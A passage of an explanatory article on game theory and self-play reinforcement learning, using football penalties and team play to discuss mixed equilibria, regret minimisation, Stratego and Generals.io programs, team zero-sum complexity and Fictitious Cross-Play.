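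Professionals play close to the equilibrium. Kickers in Palacios-Huerta's data chose the non-natural side 40.0% of the time, compared with a predicted 38.5%, and keepers chose it 42.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 42.0%. Using the payoffs above, a keeper who knew the kickers' average mixture could lower the scoring rate by only about half a percentage point, and a kicker who knew the keepers' mixture could raise it by less than a tenth of a point.

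The equilibrium also predicts that each player should do equally well on both sides, and that earlier choices shouldn't help anyone guess the next one. Among 42 players with at least 30 penalties each, Palacios-Huerta rejected equal success rates for three at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two such rejections. The players' sequences of choices also looked random, which is impressive because people in laboratory experiments usually switch too often when they try to be random. However, 30 or 40 penalties are too few to reveal small mistakes. The test couldn't rule out equal underlying rates even for a kicker who scored 90% on one side and 75% on the other.

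In a much larger sample of 12,399 penalties from 2011 to 2017, Tuyls and colleagues similarly found that neither side could gain more than about 0.4 percentage points by changing its mixture. The data fit the theory less well when they treated the middle of the goal as a separate option, because both kickers and keepers used it less than the equilibrium requires. *Testing mixed strategies in the field* (Sentana, 2025) had junior players face the same opponents repeatedly and found that their choices were also broadly consistent with the theory.

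So people can learn a mixed equilibrium through practice, at least in a game with two options. Simple self-play has trouble even with that.

### How learning goes round in circles

Suppose the kicker and keeper each keep switching to the best response to the other's latest policy. If the keeper always dives to the natural side, the kicker learns to shoot to the other side and scores 95% of the time. The keeper then switches to that side, which cuts the rate to 58%. The kicker returns to the natural side and scores 93% of the time until the keeper switches back too. This cycle can repeat forever without either player learning to mix the two sides.

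Small steps don't cure the problem. A policy gradient method shifts probability gradually towards actions that earn more reward. With scoring rates written as fractions and a step size of η, its updates in the penalty game are

change in *p* = η(0.2505 − 0.5966*q*)

change in *q* = η(0.5966*p* − 0.2299)

The kicker's change depends only on how far the keeper is from equilibrium, and the keeper's only on how far the kicker is. If *x* and *y* are the distances of *p* and *q* from equilibrium, each update changes *x* by −0.5966η*y* and *y* by +0.5966η*x*. These rules move the point around the equilibrium and never towards it. Each step is a straight line tangent to the circle, so it also ends slightly further out. With η = 0.1, one lap takes about 105 updates and the distance from equilibrium grows by about a fifth per lap, until one player chooses the same side every time.

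Such behaviour is normal for policy gradients without further safeguards. As Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, they generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in self-play under imperfect information. Some other methods can't even represent a random policy, so in rock-paper-scissors they are always as exploitable as possible. (Whole playing styles can also beat one another in a circle, which is a problem in its own right.)

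### Averages and regrets

The policies on a small circle around the equilibrium average out to roughly the equilibrium. Fictitious play, the oldest remedy for such cycling, uses this property. In every round, each player finds the best response to the average of the opponent's play so far, instead of to the opponent's latest policy. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

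If both players start on the natural side in the penalty game, the kicker's average share of non-natural shots peaks at 75% after 4 rounds, 52% after 25 and 45% after 64. The swings around 38.5% get smaller, but they also get slower. Slow convergence is a serious drawback in a large game, where finding a best response takes a full reinforcement learning run in every round.

Counterfactual regret minimisation usually reaches equilibrium faster. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by taking it. For example, a kicker who shoots to the natural side when the keeper dives there has a 69.92% chance of scoring. Shooting to the other side would have given a 94.97% chance, so the regret for that side rises by 25.05 percentage points. A common rule is to add up these regrets over many games and choose actions in proportion to the totals, ignoring any that are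 negative.

In a longer game, the method keeps a separate set of regrets for every information state, meaning everything a player knows when making a decision. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that state if the player were trying to reach it. This "counterfactual" weighting allows the method to reduce regret separately at each decision and still reduce it for the whole game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies then approach an equilibrium.

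Regret minimisation was the basis of the famous poker programs. In 2015 Cepheus used a version of it to solve, to within a negligible error, two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. In 2017 DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at the no-limit version. Both also searched during play, so search can work with hidden cards, though not over ordinary positions.

### Searching over beliefs

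One way to repair search is to include the players' uncertainty in the position. A belief is a probability for each thing that might be hidden, given the players' policies. In the penalty game, the belief after the kick is just *p*, the chance that the shot went to the non-natural side. Unlike the keeper's situation on its own, this belief does have a definite value:

value of *p* = the smaller of 92.91 − 34.61*p* and 69.92 + 25.05*p*

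The keeper picks the dive that gives the smaller number, and the kicker chooses the *p* that makes that number as large as possible. The two lines cross at 38.5%, so searching over beliefs finds the equilibrium that ordinary search missed.

This is practical in Texas hold'em because a player has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, so a program can store a probability for each. But the program has to store more probabilities as the number of hidden possibilities grows. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible arrangements at more than 10³³ in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. The method would also be awkward in human football because there is no agreed list of the plans an opponent might have in mind.

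### Policy gradients with a pull towards the middle

A more recent repair goes back to policy gradients and adds a force that pulls the policies inwards. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and other colleagues introduced in 2023, has this update:

π_(t+1) = the policy π that maximises E[*q*(*A*)] − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ. For policies π and ρ it is the sum over actions *a* of π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)), which is zero when they are identical. Each term has a separate job:

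- E[*q*(*A*)] is the average value of an action *A* drawn from the new policy, so this term favours actions that currently do well.
- α·KL(π, ρ) penalises distance from a fixed "magnet" policy ρ, often the one that chooses every action equally often. A larger α means a stronger pull.
- (1/η)·KL(π, π_t) penalises distance from the current policy π_t. A smaller η means smaller steps.

Solving the maximisation gives the new policy directly. The probability of action *a* becomes proportional to

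[π_t(*a*) · ρ(*a*)^(αη) · e^(η*q*(*a*))]^(1/(1+αη))

The outer exponent is below 1 whenever α is positive, so with an even magnet it shrinks the differences between the probabilities a little at every update. If the steps are small enough, this inward pull is stronger than the outward drift, and the policies spiral inward. The latest policy then settles, so the algorithm doesn't need to store an average of all the earlier ones.

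The pull also moves the resting point away from the true equilibrium. With an even magnet and α = 0.1, the keeper in the penalty game settles on about 50% non-natural dives instead of 42%, and a kicker who exploits this gains 1.8 percentage points. With α = 0.01, the keeper settles on about 43%, and the gain falls to 0.2 points. It therefore makes sense to start with a strong pull and weaken it during training.

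Other policy gradient methods have similar features. PPO, which Song and colleagues used for football, also limits the size of each update and usually includes a bonus for keeping the policy random. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had a bad reputation in these games because nobody had tuned it properly, and that it needed more randomness than researchers normally use in single-player problems.

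Rudolph and colleagues tested the idea on five games: Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. The games have millions of information states but are still small enough to compute exploitability exactly. They compared three generic policy gradient methods (PPO, a relative of it, and magnetic mirror descent) with four specialised ones, including versions of fictitious play and regret minimisation. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three runs each, then ran the best five combinations ten more times each. That made 7,000 runs in total, and the specialised methods did not outperform the generic ones.

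Four of the five games are closely related, though, and only one method was tested from each older family of methods. The runs also stopped after 10 million steps, when most methods were probably still improving. The results therefore don't show that generic methods are always best. But they do undermine the old belief that ordinary policy gradients can't cope with hidden information, which matters for football because so many football programs use policy gradients.

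### Ataraxos and Stratego

Stratego was a much bigger test. Players take turns moving pieces and try to capture the opponent's flag, but a piece's type usually stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, learned the game with another kind of regularised policy gradient and reached the level of top human players. According to Sokota and colleagues, such industry projects cost millions of dollars in computation, and their programs were still weaker than the best humans.

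Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, has beaten the best humans and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It starts from random play and learns by playing against itself, with strong regularisation and large updates that are both reduced later in training. A separate network then learns from the self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. This is an ordinary prediction task because the training data include the pieces' true identities.

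During a match, Ataraxos searches in four steps:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, with likelier ones coming up more often.
2. For each arrangement, the program tries out candidate moves and plays on for a while using its trained policy.
3. It estimates the value of each move from the positions it reaches.
4. It uses these estimates to make one more training-style update to its policy for this decision only, and draws its move from the result.

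The last step is the main difference from chess-style search. Ataraxos shifts its probabilities a limited distance and stays random where randomness is useful, because always picking the move with the highest estimate could make it predictable. It also samples from the 10³³ arrangements instead of listing them all. The belief network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so its guesses may be worse against an opponent who arranges pieces very differently.

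Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The margin is striking because good Stratego play involves so much randomness that even strong players lose fairly often to weaker ones. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

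These matches don't measure exploitability, which nobody can compute exactly for a game this large. A patient specialist, or another program trained only to beat Ataraxos, might still find a weakness. But Niemeijer had the time and incentive to look for one and won only once. The same techniques did well at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and at dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third.

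### Fog of war and moves at the same time

Stratego players take turns, but in Generals.io, an online strategy game, both players move simultaneously, as footballers do. They command armies on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and move every half-second. Each player sees only the squares they own and the ones next to them, plus a public count of both sides' land and troops. The first to capture the other's base, called the general, wins.

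In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four GPUs. It learned with PPO by playing against its current self, with no human games, no extra rewards and no search. It then came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public ladder. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

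The program also had to learn from rare rewards, since its self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average and gave a reward only at the end. Untrained players rarely found the enemy general by chance from a normal starting distance, so Straka and colleagues began with generals only 2 to 6 squares apart and gradually increased the distance to between 17 and 28. Extra rewards sped up early learning in a smaller experiment, but their advantage shrank as training continued.

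Straka and colleagues also used a mild form of averaging. The network that played on the ladder was a running average of the parameters of the networks from roughly the last thousand updates. It was usually stronger than the latest network, by 65 Elo points on average once training was well under way, which corresponds to scoring about 59% against it. Robinson's theorem doesn't cover this method, because averaging networks' parameters isn't the same as averaging their policies. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaging helps the program retain its ability to handle opponents it no longer meets in self-play.

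Part of the network seems to have learned to track the hidden general without being programmed to. After the two sides had met, and while the enemy general was still out of sight, one component focused most strongly on the correct three-by-three block of squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. The network's inputs included a record of past observations and of changes in the opponent's totals, which provided evidence about the general's location. A football program with a limited field of view would need a similar memory.

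Together, Stratego and Generals.io make it hard to argue that hidden information or simultaneous moves keep self-play from mastering football. However, both are two-player games, so a single player controls each side. Both programs also relied on extremely fast simulators. The Generals.io simulator can advance more than 40 million turns a second on a single GPU with random moves, while Kurach and colleagues' figure for Google Research Football works out at about 1,600 steps a second on a six-core machine. The hardware is very different, but even on a 64-thread processor without a GPU, the Generals.io simulator reached 684,000 turns a second.

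### Noise that doesn't go away

Hidden information also makes learning noisier, even after the circling has stopped. Policy gradient methods need to estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. The advantage is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), where *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and *V* is the value of the situation under the current policies.

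PPO usually estimates this with a method called generalised advantage estimation. At each step it measures a surprise,

δ_t = *r*_t + γ*V*(*s*_(t+1)) − *V*(*s*_t)

which is the reward plus the change in predicted value, with γ as the discount factor. It then adds up the current and later surprises, δ_t + λγδ_(t+1) + (λγ)²δ_(t+2) + …, where λ is between 0 and 1 and determines how much the later ones count.

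*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows that this estimate stays noisy even if the value predictions are perfect. For example, in the penalty game both shots score 79.6% of the time at equilibrium, so each has an advantage of zero. If the kicker shoots to the natural side and the keeper dives there too, the scoring chance drops to 69.9%, and with λ = γ = 1 the estimated advantage is −9.7 points. If the keeper dives the other way, the estimate is +13.3 points. The estimates average to zero, but neither is close to it, and whether the ball goes in adds more noise.

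In chess this noise can fade as the program improves, because good play doesn't have to be random. The noise persists at a mixed equilibrium because the players must keep randomising.

Fan and Farina address this by predicting the value of every available action as well as the value of the situation. The later surprises become *r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *Q*(situation, action taken), which removes the effect of lucky or unlucky action draws. With perfect predictions, the estimated advantage in the penalty example would be exactly zero whichever way the keeper dived. Real predictions are imperfect, so the method removes some noise but adds some prediction error.

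The new method seems worth the extra computation. In three of the games that Rudolph and colleagues used, its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned alternatives, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, for about 5% more computation. It also finished ahead of Slumbot, a strong poker program, over a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em without any search during play, though the margin was too small to call the win decisive.

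No one has yet shown how much this matters in football, but it could matter a lot. In Google Research Football, up to 22 players may choose partly at random at each of 3,000 steps, and every choice can add noise to the estimates for earlier ones. A lower λ would reduce the noise but make the program rely more on its own value predictions. Fan and Farina's method has to average over all the available actions, which is easy for one footballer with 19 options and impossible for a controller with 19¹¹ combinations. In dou dizhu, they got round a similar problem by splitting each complicated play into a series of small decisions with at most 35 options each. A football program could perhaps do the same by choosing each player's action in turn.

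## Why two teams are not two players

Go, chess, shogi, backgammon, Stratego and Generals.io all have one player on each side, so the minimax theorem covers them. A football match has two sides but 22 players, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply.

A football match is a two-team zero-sum game, in which all members of a team get the same result and one team's gain is the other's loss. Because teammates have no conflicting interests, a team can act like a single player with eleven bodies if its members know the same things or can tell each other what they know.

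### When a team counts as one player

Suppose two attackers face one defender. The passer plays the ball left or right, the runner runs left or right, and the defender covers one side, each without seeing the others' choices. The attackers score if the ball and the runner go to the same side and the defender covers the other.

Let *p* be the probability that the passer picks left and *q* the probability that the runner does. If they choose independently, they score with probability *pq* when the defender covers the right and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) when the defender covers the left. The smaller of these probabilities is at most 1/4, which the attackers reach when each picks left half the time.

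They can do better by flipping a coin together before the match and both following the result. The ball and the runner then always go to the same side, and the defender guesses wrong half the time.

In another version of this example, the attackers also have a goalkeeper, who sees which side the defender has covered before the passer and runner choose. If the goalkeeper can tell the passer and runner privately and in time, the attackers always score. Otherwise, the goalkeeper's information doesn't help them.

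| What the attackers can do | Chance of scoring |
|---|---|
| Choose independently | 1/4 |
| Agree on a plan before play | 1/2 |
| Also talk privately during play | 1 |

This is a football version of examples in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018). The gap can grow quickly with team size. If ten attackers must all pick the same side, independent choices succeed once in 1,024 attempts, while an agreed plan still succeeds half the time. These examples are worst cases, however, and Celli and Gatti found that teams in randomly generated games lost very little by being unable to communicate.

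The best result that a team can guarantee with independent choices is its team-maxmin value, and the policies that achieve it form a team-maxmin equilibrium. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the idea in 1997 for a team facing a single opponent. In symbols, the value is

max over *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ of min over *y* of *u*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the members' separate policies and *y* is the opponents' play. The version with correlation lets the team draw a complete plan for all its members at random before play. It replaces the separate policies with one probability distribution over such plans. In the game without the goalkeeper, the team-maxmin value is 1/4 and the value with correlation is 1/2.

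The minimax theorem fails when teammates choose independently. A defender who covers each side half the time limits the attackers to 1/2, and no defender can do better, because the attackers can both go to the less protected side. But the attackers can guarantee themselves only 1/4. With two single players, these numbers would have to be equal. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues note in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) that such a gap can arise in team games generally.

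This affects the possible goals of self-play. A team equilibrium is a pair of team policies where neither team can gain by changing its own policy, even if all its members change together. The game above has no team equilibrium when teammates choose independently. Whatever the defender does, the attackers could score at least half the time by both going to the same side, but if they settle on one side, the defender will cover it.

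An ordinary Nash equilibrium among the three individuals does exist, but it can be very bad for the attackers. Suppose both attackers always go left and the defender always covers the left, so the attackers never score. They would score every time if both went right while the defender stayed left, but neither gains by switching alone, because a runner who goes right without the ball achieves nothing.

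The theorem holds again if the members of each team agree on a plan before play. Each complete team plan then counts as one move by one player. A finite game has a finite number of such plans, though it may be enormous, so a team equilibrium always exists.

### A player who forgets

One can also picture a team as a single coordinator who makes every member's decisions. In the goalkeeper example, the coordinator learns where the defender is from what the goalkeeper sees, but has to choose for the passer without using this knowledge, because the passer doesn't have it. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, since the coordinator behaves like a player who has forgotten something.

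*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a team is equivalent to a single forgetful player in games where everyone knows how many moves have been made. Merging a team's members produces a forgetful player, and any forgetful player can be split into a team by giving each decision to a different member.

Because the coordinator forgets, the timing of its random choices matters. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who remembers everything can achieve the same behaviour by drawing a whole plan at the start or by making a fresh random choice at each decision. A forgetful player who chooses afresh loses some of the behaviour that a plan allows. If the coordinator flips one coin for the passer, forgets the result, and flips another for the runner, the attackers are back to 1/4.

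Shouting across the pitch doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because opponents can hear it too. In a game that Carminati and colleagues analyse, one player sees a hidden bit (a 0 or a 1) and sends a one-bit message that everyone hears. A teammate and an opponent then both guess the bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. Without an agreed code, the team can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time. If the team secretly flips a coin beforehand to decide whether messages will be true or reversed, the teammate always knows the bit while the opponent has to guess, so the team wins half the time. Coded calls at corners also rely on a secret agreed beforehand.

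The difficulty of playing as a team therefore depends on hidden information. Celli and Gatti point out that if players move in turn and everyone sees everything, a team gets the same value whether its members choose independently, agree on a plan or communicate. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023) note in *Team Belief DAG* that colluding poker players who secretly show each other their cards also count as one player with perfect recall.

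In Google Research Football, every policy can observe the whole pitch, so the main thing a player can't see is what its teammates are choosing at that moment. If all eleven policies share a plan and a sequence of random numbers, each can compute what the others are about to do. The team can then, in principle, play as one player, and a team equilibrium exists. Human teammates have different views of the pitch and little time to talk, so a human team is much more like the forgetful coordinator.

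### How hard team games are

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast its solving time grows with the size of the input. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows no faster than a polynomial of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Problems in NP have solutions that are quick to check but may be hard to find. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

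The first two rows of the table below concern the best result a team can guarantee, given the full tree of possible positions. The last row concerns a weaker goal, an approximate Nash equilibrium among the individual players.

| Goal | One against one | Team against one | Team against team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee with plans agreed before play | P | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Best guarantee with independent choices | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
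| Approximate Nash equilibrium | P | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete |

Carminati and colleagues proved the two team-against-team results for guarantees, and both hold even when the number of players is fixed. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP questions. Σ₂ᴾ contains those whose solutions it could check in polynomial time with the same help. Most experts believe both classes are harder than NP. Celli and Gatti show that the problem against a single opponent becomes solvable in polynomial time, which puts it in P, if the team's members can communicate privately throughout the game.

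PPAD, which contains the smaller class CLS, captures the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria in general, including in games where players' interests conflict in complicated ways. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two against two, and even if the required precision is only moderate. Having just two opposing interests therefore doesn't make equilibria easier to find in the worst case.

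*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025), by Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, studies games between two interchangeable teams of three. If both teams always use the same policy, as in simple self-play, they can settle only on an equilibrium where the two teams play alike. It shows that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so no learning method of this kind can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time in all these games unless P = PPAD.

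Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that cooperation can be hard even without an opponent. In their model, each team member chooses an action at every step based only on their own past observations. The joint action then determines the probabilities of the next situation, the team's reward and what each member observes. The problem is to decide whether the team has policies that earn at least a given total reward on average in a given number of steps. The number of steps must be smaller than the number of possible situations.

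This problem is P-complete for one controller that sees the whole situation. For one that sees only part of it, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With two or more members who observe separately, it is complete for NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time. Problems in NEXP can have exponentially long solutions that take exponential time to check. It has been proved that no polynomial-time method can solve the hardest of them, whereas nobody has proved that P and NP differ. The two-member problem remains this hard even if the members' combined observations would reveal the whole situation.

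The proof, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman set out in an earlier version from 2000, uses a tiling puzzle. The game picks two squares on a huge board and shows one to each member, who must name a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same valid tiling. Neither member knows which square the other saw, so they need a valid tiling for the entire board to be sure of avoiding a loss. The game reveals each square's position one binary digit at a time, so 40 steps are enough for a board of 1,024 by 1,024, which has more than a million squares.

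Searching over beliefs, which worked in poker, is harder in football. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a single decision-maker can summarise the past in one estimate of the current situation, but separate observers generally share no such summary. A midfielder has to consider where the striker is, what the striker has seen, and how the striker will act on it.

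*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem can become easier, dropping to NP-complete, if no member's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see. Football doesn't meet this condition, because a pass is meant to change a teammate's situation.

All these results concern the worst case, and similar results exist for the board games. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, requires exponential time. AlphaZero still became superhuman at chess, because it needed only good approximate play on the standard board. The hardness results for team games likewise rule out a fast general method for solving them exactly, but they do not rule out a strong football program.

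Small team games can be solved exactly. Carminati and colleagues replace the forgetful coordinator with one who knows only what every member of the team knows and gives each member a prescription, which specifies an action for everything that member might have seen. A football coach does something similar when telling a winger to cut inside if the full-back steps up and stay wide otherwise. This coordinator never forgets anything, so regret minimisation works again.

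The size of the new representation depends mainly on how much the teammates' information differs. If the original game has *H* positions and at most *b* actions at each decision, the new representation has at most about *H*(*b* + 1)^(*k*+1) connections. Here *k* measures the information that teammates don't share, and it equals 1 when they all know the same things.

The method took about half a minute to solve a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small research game, with 1.3 million positions and *k* = 4. An older method failed to finish in six hours. The newer method also solved a three-against-three game of Liar's Dice with about 524,000 positions in under 15 seconds. But it ran out of memory on a three-player poker game with only 33,001 positions, because *k* was 24. The older method solved that game in about a second. Human football would be far harder, since it has vastly more positions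 and the players' views differ throughout the match.

### How both teams get stuck on Scissors

A team that can't find the best joint plan may still learn a good one. But when teammates learn separately, they may fail to learn even a good plan, as *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows with a team version of rock-paper-scissors.

Each team has two members, who choose 0 or 1 at the same time. If both choose 0, the team plays Rock. If both choose 1, it plays Scissors, and if they differ, it plays Paper. (Xu and colleagues swap Paper and Scissors when they state the rules, but their analysis works only with this version.)

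Suppose both teams play Scissors. The table shows what happens if members of one team change their minds.

| Members who switch from 1 to 0 | The team now plays | Result against Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scissors | Draw |
| One | Paper | Loss |
| Both | Rock | Win |

Neither member of a team gains by switching alone, so Scissors against Scissors is a Nash equilibrium among the four individuals. Xu and colleagues call it a local equilibrium. It isn't a team equilibrium, because two teammates who switch together win every time.

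Self-play also tends toward Scissors from other starting points. If both teams start with Rock, each member could win by switching alone, which would make the team play Paper. But when both members switch for this reason, the team plays Scissors.

One can calculate this pull exactly. Suppose a team plays a copy of itself, its members choose independently, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If one member's teammate chooses 0 with probability *q*, then

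value of choosing 0 − value of choosing 1 = 3*q*(1 − *q*) − 1

Since *q*(1 − *q*) is never more than 1/4, this difference is at most −1/4. Each member therefore does better by choosing 1, whatever the current policies are, and small steps towards the better action end at Scissors. This fits the experiments, in which ordinary self-play and fictitious self-play (which also trains against past versions) both got stuck at Scissors. Changing the starting policy did not change this.

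In equilibrium, a team plays Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each, which requires an agreed plan. Members who choose independently would need probabilities *p* and *q* of choosing 0 with *pq* = 1/3 and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1/3. These equations imply *p* + *q* = 1, but then *pq* is at most 1/4, so it cannot equal 1/3. Independent members can guarantee an average of at most 1 − 2/√3, or about −0.155, by each choosing 0 about 58% of the time. This is still much better than always playing Scissors, which loses every game to a team that plays Rock.

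### Larger teams

Xu and colleagues also prove a result for teams of any size *N*. Every player again chooses 0 or 1. Unless a team unanimously chooses 0, its score is the number of its members who choose 1 minus the number of opponents who do. A team that unanimously chooses 0 beats a team that unanimously chooses 1 by *C* points. Against any other team, it wins by a small amount ε for each opponent who chooses 1.

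Suppose *N* = 10, *C* = 2 and ε = 0.1, and both teams start with everyone choosing 1. If one member of a team switches to 0, the team loses by 1. If two switch, it loses by 2, and so on up to nine, when it loses by 9. The team wins by 2 only if all ten switch. Unanimous 0 is the only team equilibrium, but a team that starts from unanimous 1 and switches one member at a time loses by more with each switch until the last.

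In self-play, the gain to a member from choosing 0 instead of 1 is at most

(*N* + 1 + 2*C* + ε)π − 1 = 15.1π − 1

where π is the probability that all nine teammates choose 0. If π is below 1/15.1, or about 6.6%, choosing 1 is better. When this is true for every member, they all shift towards 1, which makes π smaller still, so the team never reaches unanimous 0.

Untrained teams nearly always start below this threshold. If every player begins by choosing 0 half the time, π is 1/512, or about 0.2%. If each player's starting probability is instead picked at random between 0 and 1, all ten members fall below the threshold in at least 98% of cases. By the theorem, the probability of failure approaches one exponentially fast as the team grows.

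The result applies to learning methods in which the preference for one action over another never weakens if that action has always looked at least as good. Xu and colleagues list regret minimisation and fictitious self-play among these methods. The methods' convergence guarantees for two-player zero-sum games therefore don't carry over to teams whose members learn separately.

### A second team to find the weakness

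The repair that Xu and colleagues propose, Fictitious Cross-Play, trains two kinds of team policy. The main policy is meant to become the final player, while counter policies look for ways to beat it. Each round works as follows:

1. The main policy continues from where it left off. In 20% of its games by default it plays itself, and in the rest it plays saved main and counter policies, more often those that tend to beat it.
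2. A new counter policy starts from scratch, or from an early stage of training, and plays only saved versions of the main policy. It mostly meets opponents of about its own strength.
3. The program saves both new policies and begins the next round.

The main policy keeps skills such as passing because its training never restarts. The counter policy does restart, so it doesn't inherit the main policy's habits. Its opponents stay fixed while it learns, which leaves its players with the purely cooperative problem of finding a joint response. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, a main policy that always plays Scissors starts losing once a counter policy discovers Rock, and so has to adapt.

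Policy-space response oracles, an older method, also builds a population by repeatedly training new policies against saved ones. Each new policy has to learn basic skills again, which takes a lot of computation in a complex game.

In team rock-paper-scissors, Fictitious Cross-Play quickly approached playing each move a third of the time, while a version of the older method circled around that balance and approached it slowly. When the older method reused earlier policies instead of starting afresh, it got stuck playing Scissors. The final player in Fictitious Cross-Play is a mixture of saved policies. One policy is drawn for the whole team before a game, which gives the members a shared plan and lets them reach an equilibrium that they can't reach by choosing independently.

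A larger matrix game, seek-attack-defend, gave a similar result. Team members earn points by all choosing the same high-valued "seek" action. If two members attack together and no opponent defends, the other team loses all its points. A lone attacker achieves nothing, so teams whose members all seek are stuck in a local equilibrium. Ordinary self-play and several related methods got stuck there, while Fictitious Cross-Play reached the team equilibrium. However, its main policy also got stuck when it played 80% or more of its games against itself.

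Xu and colleagues prove that a frozen opponent helps in the *N*-player game. Training against a frozen team that always chooses 0 or always chooses 1 reaches unanimous 0 from every starting point where self-play does, and from some others. The theorem doesn't establish how many others there are. Against a frozen team that always chooses 1, the gain from choosing 0 is exactly (*N* + *C*)π − 1, where π is again the chance that all the teammates choose 0.

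With three players, *C* = 1.5 and everyone starting at 50%, π is 1/4 and the gain against a frozen team is 4.5/4 − 1 = +0.125, so the team learns to choose 0. In self-play from the same start, the gain would be −0.375. With ten players and *C* = 2, the gain against a frozen team is 12/512 − 1, or about −0.98, so the larger team doesn't learn to choose 0 even when its opponent is frozen. For large teams, the counter policy needs some other way to find the joint change. Xu and colleagues ran this game with three players, and Fictitious Cross-Play solved it in 85 steps, while the self-play methods had still failed after 1,000.

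MAgent Battle, a fighting game on a grid, was a more realistic test. Two teams of three move around a 15-by-15 board. Every player has 10 health points and loses 2 when hit, so it works well for teammates to attack the same opponent. Each method trained for 100 million frames, and the results are averages over three runs. To estimate exploitability, Xu and colleagues trained a new team against each finished policy for 20 million frames. The table also gives Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time.

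| Method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.66 | 782 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.21 | 1,627 |
| Policy-space response oracles, best version | 22.54 | 1,544 |
| Fictitious Cross-Play | 10.62 | 1,832 |

The self-play team stayed at the edge of the board and attacked in the opponents' direction but never approached them. A player who advanced alone would have faced three opponents. The Fictitious Cross-Play team waited for a chance to attack together, but against a defensive team it sometimes waited until the game ended in a draw.

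The exploitability figures are probably too low for all the methods, because the team that looks for weaknesses also has to learn to cooperate and can miss the joint attacks that would reveal a local equilibrium. Even so, it found a lot to exploit. A kill is worth 10 in this game, so the best policy was still some way from unbeatable.

### Whether football has such traps

Football tactics can look like the matrix games. In an offside trap, defenders step forward together to leave a striker behind them. If one defender steps up alone, the others keep the striker onside and the defence has a gap. Pressing can fail in the same way if one player chases the ball while the rest stay back.

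But these tactics don't show that football has a local equilibrium of this kind. In the ten-player game, every partial change makes things worse until the last member joins in. In football, two players pressing together may well do better than one, and three better than two, so separate learners could reach the full tactic gradually. Nobody has worked out which description fits the eleven-a-side game.

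Whether a team falls into the trap also depends on how it learns. If a single controller chose both members' actions in team rock-paper-scissors, it would soon discover that Rock beats Scissors, and the game would become ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Letting one member choose first and tell the other could work too. But giving both members the same network wouldn't be enough if they still chose independently. A small change to their shared probability of choosing 0 has the same effect as both members making that change separately, and each member's separate change would move the team towards Scissors.

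The theorem also assumes that members know the average value of each action exactly. Real training uses noisy samples and keeps some randomness in the policies, so a team might find a joint change by chance. This could happen often with two members, but if ten members each independently try something new 10% of the time, all ten would do so together once in ten billion attempts.

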